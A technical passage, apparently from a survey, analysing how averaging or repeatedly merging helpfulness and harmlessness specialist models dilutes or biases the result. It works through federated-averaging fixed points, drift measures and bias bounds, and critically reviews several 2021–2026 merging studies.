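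The experiment closest to such a test examined whether a merged model can still tell degrees of harm apart. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to refuse harmful prompts, including disguised ones, and another to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. A successful merge would refuse harmful prompts as readily as the first model and grade medical prompts as accurately as the second.

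| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model kept nearly all of its tendency to refuse but lost most of its ability to grade harm. Three other merging methods did no better, with at most 12.9% of grades correct. If refusal survives a merge more easily than judgement about harm, the merged model may refuse about as often as intended but in the wrong cases, as it would if it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness inconsistently.

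The merged model may have lost less ability than its collapse in score suggests. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, yet the starting model scored 0.3%, so most of its replies probably didn't contain a usable grade. The merged model may also have stopped replying with a grade while still being able to tell a mild harm from a severe one. The experiment can't show whether it lost that ability or only stopped giving grades.

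Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in length between the task vectors. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in each layer, partly because the refusal specialist had about 29 times as much training data. Equal coefficients therefore didn't give the two specialists equal influence. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to match the grading data, the plain average still got only 10.5% of grades right, and its refusal of harmful prompts fell to 58.8%. Merging with DARE-TIES now favoured the grading specialist, with 20.0% of grades correct but only 29.2% of harmful prompts refused. They didn't try unequal coefficients, and none of their eight merges kept both abilities.

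## Where repeated averaging settles

A developer can fix dilution by restarting the specialists from the merged model, training them again and averaging again, over several rounds. In Patel and colleagues' example, two specialists each need to change a different weight. In every round, each specialist makes more of the change it needs, and training the other doesn't undo it. With full training, each round halves the remaining distance to the shared optimum, so after five rounds the merged model has about 97% of both changes.

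The curvature problem remains when averaging is repeated. If training different specialists moves the same weights towards different optima, repeated averaging still converges reliably, but usually to a model other than the joint optimum, and further rounds then bring it no closer.

### Client drift

In the two-weight example, the specialists' own optima are at $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Suppose both specialists start a round at the joint optimum, $(0.1,0.9)$, and take local steps of size 0.1.

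In $x$, the helpfulness gradient is −0.9 and the harmlessness gradient is 0.9. After one step the specialists are at 0.19 and 0.01, and their average is still 0.1. At the second step the gradients no longer cancel. The harmlessness loss curves nine times as sharply in $x$, so the harmlessness specialist has almost reached its optimum and its gradient has fallen to 0.09, while the helpfulness gradient is still −0.81. After five steps the helpfulness specialist is at 0.47, the harmlessness specialist is at almost exactly 0, and the average is 0.23. The same happens in $y$ with the specialists' roles swapped, so one round moves an already optimal model from $(0.1,0.9)$ to $(0.23,0.77)$.

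This is client drift. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it slows federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients.

The specialists' movement towards their separate optima does no harm if it cancels when they are averaged. If both losses had the same curvature, the specialists would move equally far in opposite directions and their average would stay at the joint optimum. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, warn against treating all disagreement as error, because clients' gradients at the joint optimum can be large and still cancel. The goal should therefore be to make the specialists' movements cancel, rather than to make the specialists agree more closely for its own sake.

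### The fixed point

The place where repeated averaging settles has an exact formula for quadratic losses. Take one weight $\theta$ and a loss with curvature $h$ and optimum $c$, whose gradient is $h(\theta-c)$. Each local step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to $c$ by $1-\eta h$, so $K$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta h)^K$. The total movement is

$$\theta-\theta_K=\big[1-(1-\eta h)^K\big](\theta-c)=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}\;\cdot\;h(\theta-c).$$

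The last factor is the gradient at the start of the round, so $K$ local steps multiply that gradient by

$$q(h)=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

With one step, $q(h)=\eta$ whatever the curvature. With more steps, $q(h)$ is smaller in sharp directions, where a specialist soon gets close to its optimum and has little distance left to cover. (All this assumes that $\eta h$ is less than 1, so that steps don't overshoot.)

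Let $r(h)=h\,q(h)=1-(1-\eta h)^K$, which is the share of the way to its own optimum that a specialist travels in one round. A round leaves the merged model unchanged when the weighted movements cancel, so that $\sum_i w_i\,r(h_i)(\theta-c_i)=0$. The fixed point is therefore an average of the specialists' optima, weighted by $w_i\,r(h_i)$. For many weights, $R_i=I-(I-\eta H_i)^K$ takes the place of $r(h_i)$, and

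$$\theta_{\text{fix}}=\Big(\sum_i w_iR_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_iR_i\,\theta_i .$$

This is the formula for the joint optimum with $R_i$ in place of the Hessian $H_i$. With one local step, $R_i=\eta H_i$, the $\eta$ cancels, and the fixed point is the joint optimum. As $K$ grows, every $R_i$ approaches the identity matrix and the fixed point approaches the plain weighted average.

In the example, five steps of size 0.1 take a specialist 41% of the way to its optimum where its curvature is 1, and almost all the way where its curvature is 9. The fixed point therefore has $x=0.41/(0.41+1)=0.29$. The table gives results for other numbers of steps.

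| Local steps per round | Settles at | Loss on each value | Distance to the fixed point left after each round | Ratio between exchange rates in $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.45 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | (0.16, 0.84) | 0.47 | 41% | 3 |
| 5 | (0.29, 0.71) | 0.63 | 30% | 14 |
| 10 | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.88 | 17% | 34 |
| To convergence | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.25 | 0% | 81 |

Longer local training gets the merged model to its fixed point in fewer rounds, but the fixed point is worse. If the specialists train to convergence, the average does not change after the first round, because they return to $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ in every later round. Longer training can still give a lower joint loss at first. Starting from $(0,0)$, the joint loss after one round is 0.88 with five local steps per round, compared with 0.96 with one. After two rounds, it is 0.68 with five steps and 0.58 with one.

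The last column is the most relevant to coherence. The exchange rates for weapons requests and for questions like the shop owner's are equal at the joint optimum, but they differ by a factor of 14 with five local steps. The merged model then behaves as if helpfulness had a weight of 0.79 when someone asks about weapons and 0.21 when the shop owner asks about theft. For the plain average, these weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

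A real network has a wide range of curvatures, and the effect of repeated averaging at each curvature depends on the product $\eta Kh$. In directions that are flat for every specialist, where $\eta Kh$ is far below 1, $r(h)$ is close to $\eta Kh$. Specialists then count in proportion to their curvature, so repeated averaging should behave like joint training. In directions that are sharp for all of them, where $\eta Kh$ is far above 1, $r(h)$ is close to 1. Specialists then count equally whatever their curvature, so repeated averaging should behave like plain averaging.

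### Each round is a step on a surrogate objective

Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, describe the same behaviour in terms of what the procedure optimises. They prove that, for quadratic losses, each round is exactly one gradient step on a surrogate objective. The surrogate keeps every client's optimum but replaces its Hessian $H_i$ with $Q_iH_i$, where the distortion matrix is

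$$Q_i=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H_i)^k .$$

Multiplying $Q_iH_i$ by $\eta$ gives $R_i$. In the example, five local steps turn curvatures that differ by a factor of 9 into surrogate curvatures that differ by a factor of 2.4.

Charles and Konečný argue that client drift speeds up convergence, but to a less accurate point. Researchers had usually described it as slowing convergence. The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the largest curvature of a loss divided by its smallest. A loss with a high condition number is like a long, narrow valley, where steps short enough to be safe across the valley make little progress along it. With the best step size, each round multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, which is 0.8 for a condition number of 9 and 0.42 for 2.4.

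In a single merge, the outer step size can partly make up for dilution. Over many rounds, if it is small enough for the process to converge, it affects only how fast the merged model approaches the surrogate's optimum. This is because the server multiplies the average movement by the outer step size, and at the fixed point that movement is zero. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous round's movement, doesn't change the fixed point either. Charles and Konečný show that momentum speeds convergence without making the final model less accurate. A developer who finds that repeated merging has settled in a bad place therefore can't fix it by rescaling the merge.

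Exact surrogates of this kind exist only for quadratic losses. Charles and Konečný also trained a small image network on handwritten characters with 50 local steps per round, and server momentum again sped up training. In further experiments with non-convex losses, the clients' learning rate still controlled a trade-off between speed and accuracy. These results are some evidence that the pattern holds in real networks, though none of them come from language models.

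The trade is also less attractive for combining value specialists than for training across phones, because a developer who holds both preference datasets has little need to reduce communication. Long local training makes more sense when separate teams want to work independently for weeks at a time.

### The bias-conditioning frontier

Molly Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, proves a limit on how far cleverer forms of local training can avoid the error while still converging fast. Her proof covers quadratic losses whose curvatures all lie between $\mu$ and $L$.

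The result covers any procedure that multiplies each component of a client's gradient by a positive number $q(h)$ that depends only on the component's curvature $h$, with the same function $q$ for every client. This includes taking any fixed number of local gradient steps, and FedProx, which penalises clients for moving away from the server's model. The result doesn't cover SCAFFOLD or FedSplit, because they add other kinds of correction.

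Wang compares procedures on two measures. The conditioning $\chi$ is the largest value of $h\,q(h)$ between $\mu$ and $L$ divided by the smallest, so a lower $\chi$ guarantees faster convergence. The bias is the distance from the fixed point to the joint optimum in the worst case. For a given $\chi$, no procedure of this kind can guarantee a bias below

$$\zeta_*\;\frac{L-\mu\chi}{2\mu L\sqrt{\chi}},$$

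where $\zeta_*$ is the heterogeneity at the optimum, here the root-mean-square length of the clients' gradients there. Ordinary local gradient steps already achieve this limit, provided that $\eta$ is at most $1/L$. Changing the number of steps, the step size or the strength of a FedProx penalty therefore only moves the developer along the same curve.

The reason is easiest to see with one weight. Let $g_i$ be specialist $i$'s gradient at the joint optimum. The fixed point then lies at a distance of

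$$\frac{\big|\sum_i w_i\,q(h_i)\,g_i\big|}{\sum_i w_i\,r(h_i)}$$

from the joint optimum. The weighted gradients sum to zero, so the numerator is the size of the covariance between $q(h_i)$ and $g_i$. It can't exceed the standard deviation of $q(h_i)$ times $\zeta_*$. The worst case is therefore the one with the greatest spread in $q(h_i)$ relative to the average of $r(h_i)$.

Wang finds it by applying the Bhatia–Davis inequality to $q(h_i)$ across specialists. Under this inequality, a quantity between $v$ and $u$ with mean $a$ has a variance of at most $(u-a)(a-v)$, and reaches that maximum only when it takes no values other than $v$ and $u$. In the worst case, therefore, some specialists have the smallest allowed curvature and the rest have the largest. The proof of Lemma 3, which limits how much a single mixing coefficient can lose in one merge, applies the same inequality to the ideal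 mixing coefficient in each direction. Both bounds are therefore tightest when one value is as sharp as possible where the other is as flat as possible.

The two-weight example is built this way and comes close to the worst case. With $\mu=1$, $L=9$ and $\zeta_*=1.27$, the bound for five local steps is 0.30, and the fixed point is 0.27 from the joint optimum. For training to convergence, the bound and the actual distance are both 0.57.

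Real merges may do much better than the worst case, which covers all possible clients and weightings, while a developer has two or three particular specialists. If their Hessians are identical, there is no bias, but Wang's formula still allows for some bias if those Hessians contain both flat and sharp directions. The formula also ignores how much compute local training takes. For FedProx-style training with exact local solutions, Wang extends the bound to all smooth losses with a single well-defined minimum, but a language model's loss isn't of that kind either. A developer also can't calculate $\zeta_*$ without the gradients at a joint optimum that nobody has found.

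### What smaller steps change

Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, use an even simpler example to show why a fixed step size never removes the error. Two clients have losses $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ and $(x-50)^2$, so the joint optimum is at 34.3. If each client takes two local steps per round, federated averaging settles at a distance of

$$\frac{94\,\eta}{3(6-5\eta)}$$

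from it. The distance is 0.57 for a step size of 0.1, and 0.05 for a step size of 0.01. It reaches zero only if the step size does.

Shrinking the step size from round to round therefore leads to the joint optimum, but more slowly. With a fixed step size, every round removes at least a constant share of the remaining distance to the fixed point, while with shrinking steps that share gets smaller and smaller. Mitra and colleagues call this trade-off the speed-accuracy conflict. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for some well-behaved losses, federated averaging with two or more local steps still has an excess loss of order $1/R^2$ after $R$ rounds, even with exact gradients. On such problems, cutting the excess loss to a quarter takes about twice as many rounds.

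Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, work out how the error depends on the step size. For losses with a single well-defined minimum, they prove that federated averaging with exact gradients converges to a unique point. When $\eta K$ is small and the clients have equal weight, that point differs from the joint optimum by approximately

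$$\frac{\eta(K-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \bar H^{-1}(H_i-\bar H)\,g_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of clients, $\bar H$ is the average Hessian and $g_i$ is client $i$'s gradient, with the Hessian and gradients both evaluated at the joint optimum. In the two-weight example, the formula predicts an error of 0.014 in $x$ for five steps of size 0.01, and the exact error is 0.015. At a step size of 0.1, the error is 0.19.

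In the formula, error arises only when the clients differ in both their gradients and their Hessians. If they all have the same Hessian, or if every client's gradient is zero, there is no error. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that either kind of heterogeneity can be large when the other is absent. For quadratic losses, Mangold and colleagues also give an upper bound on the bias, proportional to the product of the two kinds. The bound is loose in the example. For five steps of size 0.1, it allows a distance of 2.0 when the true distance is 0.27. But it is correctly zero for specialists with the same Hessian, while Wang's tighter bound may not be.

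Noise in the gradients adds a separate error when losses aren't quadratic. The noise makes the weights jitter around the optimum, and if the loss rises more steeply on one side, the jitter pushes the model, on average, towards the gentler side. This part of the bias is proportional to $\eta/N$ and exists even when all clients have the same loss. Ordinary training of a single model on noisy gradients has a similar bias, so this part is no reason to prefer joint training. Only the part due to heterogeneity comes from averaging specialists with different objectives.

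A smaller step size helps only if the specialists also move less between averages. Fifty steps of size 0.01 settle at $x=0.285$, almost the same as five steps of size 0.1. Learning-rate schedules for language models typically lower the step size during each training run, but that doesn't improve the merged model if every specialist still trains close to convergence. The schedule has to make the specialists move less in each successive round.

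Reducing the outer step size doesn't help either, because in Sun and Tao's error bound this shrinks the contribution of noise but not that of a persistent bias in the average direction. The local step size matters instead, because it controls the distance between the surrogate's optimum and the true one, as Charles and Konečný (2020) show in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*. In their experiments, tuning learning rates was often enough for near-optimal performance when communication was limited, and they give a method for lowering the rates automatically.

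Mangold and colleagues propose reducing the error with Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. The developer runs the procedure twice, with step sizes $\eta$ and $2\eta$, then subtracts the second result from twice the first. Because the error is roughly proportional to the step size, most of it cancels. In the two-weight example with five local steps, step sizes of 0.05 and 0.1 settle at $x=0.19$ and $x=0.29$, and extrapolation gives 0.094, close to the correct 0.1. In tests on synthetic data, the method reduced the error from noise but only partly removed the error from heterogeneity. It would be riskier with a language model, because it moves the weights outside the range between the two trained models, and the linear approximation may fail there.

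Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, causes another complication because it rescales each weight's gradient according to that gradient's recent size. Two specialists may therefore rescale gradients for the same weight differently. Sun and Tao show that gradients that cancel at the joint optimum may stop cancelling after rescaling. With Adam, even averaging after every step isn't quite joint training. In an extreme version, each specialist moves every weight by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers its loss. In the two-weight example, their steps would then cancel at every point between their optima, so an average that started there would never move. Rescaling the average movement at the server avoids the problem if the same positive factors are used for all specialists.

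### Average drift at the optimum

Despite these results, federated averaging often works very well in practice. Jianyu Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that standard analyses exaggerate the problem. These analyses add up the differences between the clients' gradients without accounting for the possibility that the clients' drifts cancel out.

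They propose a more direct measure, the average drift at the optimum. Every client starts at the joint optimum and takes $K$ local steps. The measure, $\rho$, is the length of their average movement divided by $\eta K$. It is zero if the movements cancel, even if each one is large. In the two-weight example, five local steps move the average by 0.19, which gives $\rho=0.38$. If both losses had a curvature of 5 in both directions, $\rho$ would be zero, although the values would conflict more.

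For losses with a single well-defined minimum, Jianyu Wang and colleagues prove that differences between clients' data affect the final error by an amount at most proportional to $\rho^2$. When $\rho$ is zero, the convergence rate they prove is the same as if all clients had the same data.

They then measured drift on two common federated benchmarks, handwritten characters and next-word prediction on Stack Overflow posts. They trained a model on all the data together to approximate the joint optimum, then let the clients take local steps from it. On both benchmarks, the average drift stayed close to zero as the number of steps increased. At intermediate stages of federated training on the handwriting data, the older kind of bound was about ten times larger than the quantity it was meant to estimate. This may help explain why SCAFFOLD beats federated averaging on data constructed to be very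 heterogeneous but performs about the same as it on many realistic datasets.

Their theoretical example may explain why drift is so small. The clients fit linear models to different inputs, but the same rule, plus random noise, generates all their labels. Each client's optimum differs from the true model only because the client's sample is limited. These errors are independent, so they cancel across many clients. With $M$ clients holding $n$ examples each, the drift is of order $1/\sqrt{nM}$, while typical gradients at the optimum are of order $1/\sqrt n$.

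### Different prompts and opposed targets

The handwriting data resemble this example because people write the letter "a" in different ways but agree that it is an "a". For value specialists, the drift is likely to be small only to the extent that they agree in this way.

Much of the specialists' training may be compatible. A helpfulness dataset might reward clear recipes and working code, while a harmlessness dataset rewards refusing to explain how to build a bomb. These prompts are different, and a large enough model can satisfy both datasets. Every specialist's gradient is zero at such a model, so none of them drifts away from it, regardless of the curvatures or the number of local steps. Repeated averaging can then reach the joint optimum even though a single average would not.

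If one dataset rewards a full answer to the shop owner's question and the other rewards a refusal, no model can satisfy both. The specialists' gradients at the joint optimum can't all be zero, and more data won't shrink them. In Jianyu Wang and colleagues' example, clients disagree because of sampling error, which fades as data accumulate. Here the labels themselves conflict, so more comparisons only make each specialist more certain. There are also only two or three specialists to average over, rather than many clients.

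Opposed targets lead to a bad fixed point only if the clients' curvatures also differ. In linear regression, clients that see the same inputs have the same curvature. Targets and curvatures can each match or differ, which gives four cases.

| | Compatible targets | Opposed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of prompts | Settles at the joint optimum | Settles at the joint optimum |
| Different mix of prompts | Settles at the joint optimum | Usually settles somewhere else |

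The table is only a guide for language models, for the same reasons that the regression analogy is loose. But it suggests that the risk comes from prompts on which the values disagree and which appear much more often in one specialist's data than in the other's.

The two-weight example fits that description. Its curvatures could arise if nine in ten of the helpfulness specialist's prompts were questions like the shop owner's and one in ten were weapons requests, with the proportions reversed for harmlessness. Training both specialists on an equal mix would make every curvature 5, which would remove the bias and make averaging exact. But the joint optimum would move to $(0.5,0.5)$, which is a worse target because the model would land halfway between answering and refusing on weapons requests as well as on the shop owner's question.

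The target gets worse because the uneven mix contained useful information about where each value matters most. If developers collect both kinds of preference on the same prompts, as the theory recommends, the labels have to provide that information instead. People judging harmlessness would need to record that a full answer to the shop owner is only slightly worse than a refusal, while instructions for a weapon are much worse. Simple comparisons may not record this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward depends on how often people prefer one reply to the other, so a mild preference that everyone shares looks the same as a strong one.

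It is unclear how much real value datasets conflict. Bai and colleagues' large preference models learned both values with little loss of accuracy, while Tanwar and Atanasova's small, jointly trained models lost many of the specialists' correct judgements. Both results could hold if the datasets conflict only on borderline requests and small models also lack the capacity to learn the rest.

Jianyu Wang and colleagues' measure could help answer the question. A developer could train a small model jointly on both values, then train two copies of it for one round, one as a helpfulness specialist and the other as a harmlessness specialist, and compare the average of their weight changes with the individual changes. The developer should also compare the averaged model's replies with the jointly trained model's, separately for ordinary and borderline prompts. Borderline requests may be so rare in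 the data that the overall drift looks negligible even when replies to the shop owner have changed completely.

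## Results of merging repeatedly during training

According to the fixed-point theory, merging several times during training should remove dilution but will usually leave the merged model short of the joint optimum. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist, merge them at several frequencies, and compare the results with joint training. The nearest experiment merges specialists for designing molecules, designing DNA and writing summaries, and none of its rewards concerns harmlessness. Another includes safety as one of four skills. A third trains for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but gives every client both rewards.

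### Merging every m steps

In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) propose Iterative Rewarded Soups (IterativeRS). Each specialist trains on its own reward by reinforcement learning. Every $m$ steps, the method averages the specialists' weights and restarts all of them from the average, until each has taken $T$ steps. This is federated averaging with $m$ local steps per round.

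With $m=1$ and plain gradient steps, IterativeRS is joint training on the weighted sum of rewards, and with $m=T$ it is rewarded soups, which merges once at the end. Ghari and colleagues argue that joint training may fail to learn the skills each reward requires, while a single merge may combine specialists that have moved too far apart, so an intermediate $m$ could work better than either.

They prove a convergence bound, taking most of the steps from an earlier analysis of federated averaging. It assumes that every loss has curvature between $\mu$ and $h$, with $\mu$ above zero (strong convexity), and that no gradient is longer than $G$. The step size must also shrink during training, in proportion to $1/(\gamma+t)$ at step $t$, where $\gamma=\max\{8h/\mu,\,m\}-1$. If the specialists have equal weights and all of them train in every round, the merged model's joint loss exceeds the minimum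 by at most

$$\frac{4h}{\mu^2(\gamma+T)}\Big[3h\Delta^*+4(m-1)^2G^2\Big]+\frac{\gamma h}{2(\gamma+T)}\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2 .$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the joint loss at the joint optimum minus the average loss the specialists could reach separately. It is 0.45 in the two-weight example. Like $\zeta_*$, it measures conflict but ignores differences in curvature.

For a fixed $m$, the bound shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, as the fixed-point theory predicts for shrinking steps. With a constant step size, the guarantee no longer holds. Ghari and colleagues used Adam and report a single learning rate for each task, so the theorem probably doesn't describe the models they trained. A language model's losses also aren't convex, as they acknowledge.

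The bound is nearly useless for a single final merge. When $m=T$ and $T$ is large, the term with $G^2$ is roughly $8hTG^2/\mu^2$, so it grows as training gets longer. The last term stays near $\tfrac h4\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2$, which is half the starting model's maximum possible excess loss. The total is then larger than that maximum, which already follows from the assumptions without any training. A single merge may still work well, but that can't be proved from this theorem.

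Ghari and colleagues' bound is lowest at $m=1$, which is joint training, although they suggest that a moderate $m$ may give the best trade-off. They reason that a large $m$ increases $\gamma$ and so reduces the $\Delta^*$ term. But strong convexity, which they assume, limits $\Delta^*$ to $G^2/2\mu$, and with $\Delta^*$ that small, the other terms always grow by more than the $\Delta^*$ term shrinks as $m$ increases. If merging every few steps does better than joint training in practice, the theorem does not explain why.

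### Molecules, DNA and summaries

Ghari and colleagues tested IterativeRS on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. The molecule task used rewards for high polarisability, a moderate gap between two electron energy levels, and low internal energy. The DNA task used rewards for a sequence's regulatory activity in each of three cell types. In the third task, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct summarised Reddit posts, and three public reward models scored the summaries, one of them for faithfulness to the post. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

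| Task | Merged every | Joint training | Single final merge | IterativeRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 4 of 100 steps | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA | 8 of 200 steps | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 40 of 160 steps | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

IterativeRS has the best average on every task, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. For molecules and DNA, Ghari and colleagues generated 10,000 samples from each model and scored only the Pareto-optimal ones, those that no other sample from the same model beat. Scoring only these samples is reasonable for drug design, where a chemist needs just a few good candidates. But a chat model has to give every user a good reply, and this measure ignores most bad replies.

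The DNA result also depends on the training algorithm. The scores in the table come from PPO, a standard method that trains a second network to predict rewards. When Ghari and colleagues switched to RLOO, which doesn't need that network, joint training scored 0.579, the single merge 0.581 and IterativeRS 0.583. They report no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be noise. The single merge was also much more even across the three rewards, scoring 5.72 to IterativeRS's 3.99 on a measure that divides a sample's average reward by the spread of its rewards. IterativeRS was the least even of the three methods on molecules too.

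The summarization test is the most relevant because it uses a language model and its scores cover every summary. IterativeRS beat both alternatives on all three rewards and had the most even scores. Some of the improvement may come from its repeated search for mixing coefficients. At every merge, it tried seven sets of coefficients and kept the model with the highest average reward, whereas the single merge made that choice once and joint training never did. In a separate DNA test, choosing among ten sets at each merge scored slightly worse than always using equal coefficients, so the search doesn't always help.

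A better merging method can also provide some of the gain from repeated merging. On molecules, using MolMoE, a merging method designed for molecular models, raised the score of a single merge from 1.306 to 1.340, about a third of the way to IterativeRS's score. When both used MolMoE, repeated merging still scored 0.060 higher than a single merge.

These results don't show how merge frequency affects performance, because Ghari and colleagues report only one value of $m$ per task. Merging repeatedly beat a single merge by about 7% for molecules, 5% for DNA and 2% for summaries. The summary task also had the fewest merges, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to mean much.

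The comparison with joint training also has problems. Ghari and colleagues say that their joint-training baseline differs from the formula that $m=1$ reproduces. Each specialist also seems to have taken as many steps as the jointly trained model, which would give the merging methods three times as many updates in total. The quadratic theory otherwise gives little reason to expect local steps to do better than joint training. In the two-weight example, five joint steps from $(0,0)$ reduce the joint loss to 0.45, while one round of five local steps reduces it only to 0.88. A sweep over $m$ with the total number of updates held fixed would resolve much of this uncertainty.

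### Merging five times instead of once

In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared merging once with merging five times, which they call many-shot merging, keeping the number of updates the same. From each of four base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained specialists in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding and safety, using 1,000 examples for each. They merged the specialists with task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and ConsensusTA, which keeps a weight's change only if enough tasks agree on it. They divided each merged model's score by the specialist's, so 1 means the merged model matched the specialist.

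Five merges gave a higher average than one in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was TIES on Qwen-3-4B, which fell from 1.108 to 1.087. The gain for TIES on Llama-3.1-8B looks doubtful because five of the six test scores are identical to three decimal places after one merge and after five, which suggests a copying error. The overall pattern is still fairly convincing, and it is the best evidence that repeated merging helps language models whose specialists have different goals.

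The safety results are much less encouraging. Scores fell in eight of the 16 comparisons, all among the 12 that didn't use Qwen. With task arithmetic on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the safety test dropped from 79% to 44% while the average over all skills rose from 0.704 to 0.785, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop. The safety scores are all whole percentages, so the test may have used only about 100 prompts, but a 35-point drop is too large to be noise. The test, XSTest, measures exaggerated refusal, and Im and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the merged model may have refused more harmless requests, complied with more harmful ones, or both.

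One possible cause is how many-shot merging applies its scaling factor. Federated averaging measures each round's movement from the latest merged model, but Im and colleagues measure task vectors from the original one, so a factor above 1 enlarges the progress of earlier rounds again. Suppose training moves a weight from 0 towards 1 in every specialist, covering 41% of the remaining distance each round. With a factor of 1.5, the merged weight is 0.6 after one round, 1.2 after two and 2.4 after five. A factor that works for one merge can therefore be far too large for five. Im and colleagues tuned the factor on validation data, and for their own method they describe schedules that bring it towards 1 over the rounds, which should limit the problem.

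They also try to prove that many-shot merging gives a lower loss, under a condition that they checked in experiments. But the proof subtracts an upper bound on one loss from an upper bound on the other, which doesn't show which loss is lower. The measured losses are better evidence. On Llama-3.2-3B, many-shot merging lowered the average loss over the four tasks with every merging method, for example from 2.97 to 2.00 with task arithmetic.

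### Weighting specialists by their loss gaps

Im and colleagues' own method, METIS, changes the mixing coefficients from round to round. After local training, it measures a loss gap for each task $t$,

$$g_t=L_t(\text{last merged model})-L_t(\text{specialist } t),$$

and makes the task's coefficient proportional to $\exp(g_t/s)$, where $s$ controls how sharply the coefficients differ. A task on which the last merged model did badly thus counts for more in the next merge. METIS also discards changes to weights on which too few tasks agree.

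METIS had the highest average on all four base models. On Llama-3.2-3B it scored 1.015, compared with 0.945 for the best of the four standard methods with five merges and 0.884 for a model trained on mixed data. It scored 0.872 on its worst task, compared with 0.641 for the best single merge on its worst task. When Im and colleagues removed one component of METIS at a time, going back to a single merge hurt performance the most.

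Loss gaps are a questionable way to weight values. A value gets a larger coefficient if its loss has a larger scale or if a specialist can relearn it quickly, regardless of how important people think it is. The coefficients also change during training, so developers can't use them to set a particular trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Favouring whichever objective is doing worst is itself a value judgement, similar to worst-group aggregation.

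### Bringing back a specialist that lags behind

A developer can also merge a single specialist again when the combined model falls behind on that specialist's skill. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) tests this in a pipeline that first averages several specialists, then trains the result to imitate them. Averaging alone kept 74% of the specialist's gain on business understanding, but only about a third on instruction following. On general reasoning, the averaged model did worse than the model before merging.

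After the imitation training, general reasoning scored 96.9, where 100 is the specialist's level, and further imitation hardly changed it. Merging the general-reasoning specialist in again raised the score to 100.0, but domain reasoning fell from 100.2 to 96.6. Re-merging all the specialists and repeating the imitation stage left general reasoning at 96.6. So an extra merge can restore one skill while weakening another, and more training from the specialists is then needed to repair the damage. One model could in principle have all these skills in full, but two values that require opposite replies to the shop owner would be harder to restore together this way.

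Another option is to make the specialists less specialised. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains each branch on data from all the domains, weighted towards the branch's own, to keep the branches compatible. This fits the theory, since specialists that see more similar prompts should have more similar curvatures. There may be no general rule for how long specialists should train between merges. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that, for small language models merged once, the best training time depends strongly on the merging method.

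### FIRM gives every client both values

In *FIRM*, Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026) use federated averaging to train models for helpfulness and harmlessness, with prompts from Bai and colleagues' data. Each client has both reward models, resolves the conflict between them locally, and sends a single set of weights to the server. The paper doesn't supply the missing experiment, because these clients aren't value specialists.

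The clients use a version of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. At every local step, a client computes a gradient $g_j$ for each objective and chooses non-negative weights $a_j$, summing to one, that minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_jg_j\Big\|^2+b\sum_j a_j^2 .$$

The original algorithm has only the first term, which selects the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A small enough step along that average improves every objective, unless the average is zero. In that case, no small step can improve all the objectives at once, and the model is Pareto-stationary. Pareto-stationarity is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be undominated.

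Nourzad and colleagues added the second term because the original rule is unstable when the gradients are similar. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has a squared length of 1, the harmlessness gradient has a squared length of 1.02, and their inner product is 1. The rule then puts all the weight on helpfulness. If sampling noise swaps the two lengths, all the weight goes to harmlessness. Two clients with identical prompts and rewards can therefore follow different objectives because they sampled different replies. With $b=0.05$, the same swap changes the weight on helpfulness only from 0.58 to 0.42.

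They call the resulting error multi-objective disagreement drift. For $M$ objectives, $K$ local steps of size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ prompts, it adds a term of order

$$\frac{M^{3/2}\,\eta K}{b\sqrt B}$$

to their convergence bound, which covers a simplified version of the algorithm. Quadrupling the batch size halves this term, and so does doubling $b$. Neither would help with value specialists. A specialist has only one objective and so has no weights to choose, and its disagreement with the other specialist wouldn't fade with larger batches. Differences between the clients' rewards enter the bound as a separate term, which doesn't shrink with longer training, larger batches or a larger $b$.

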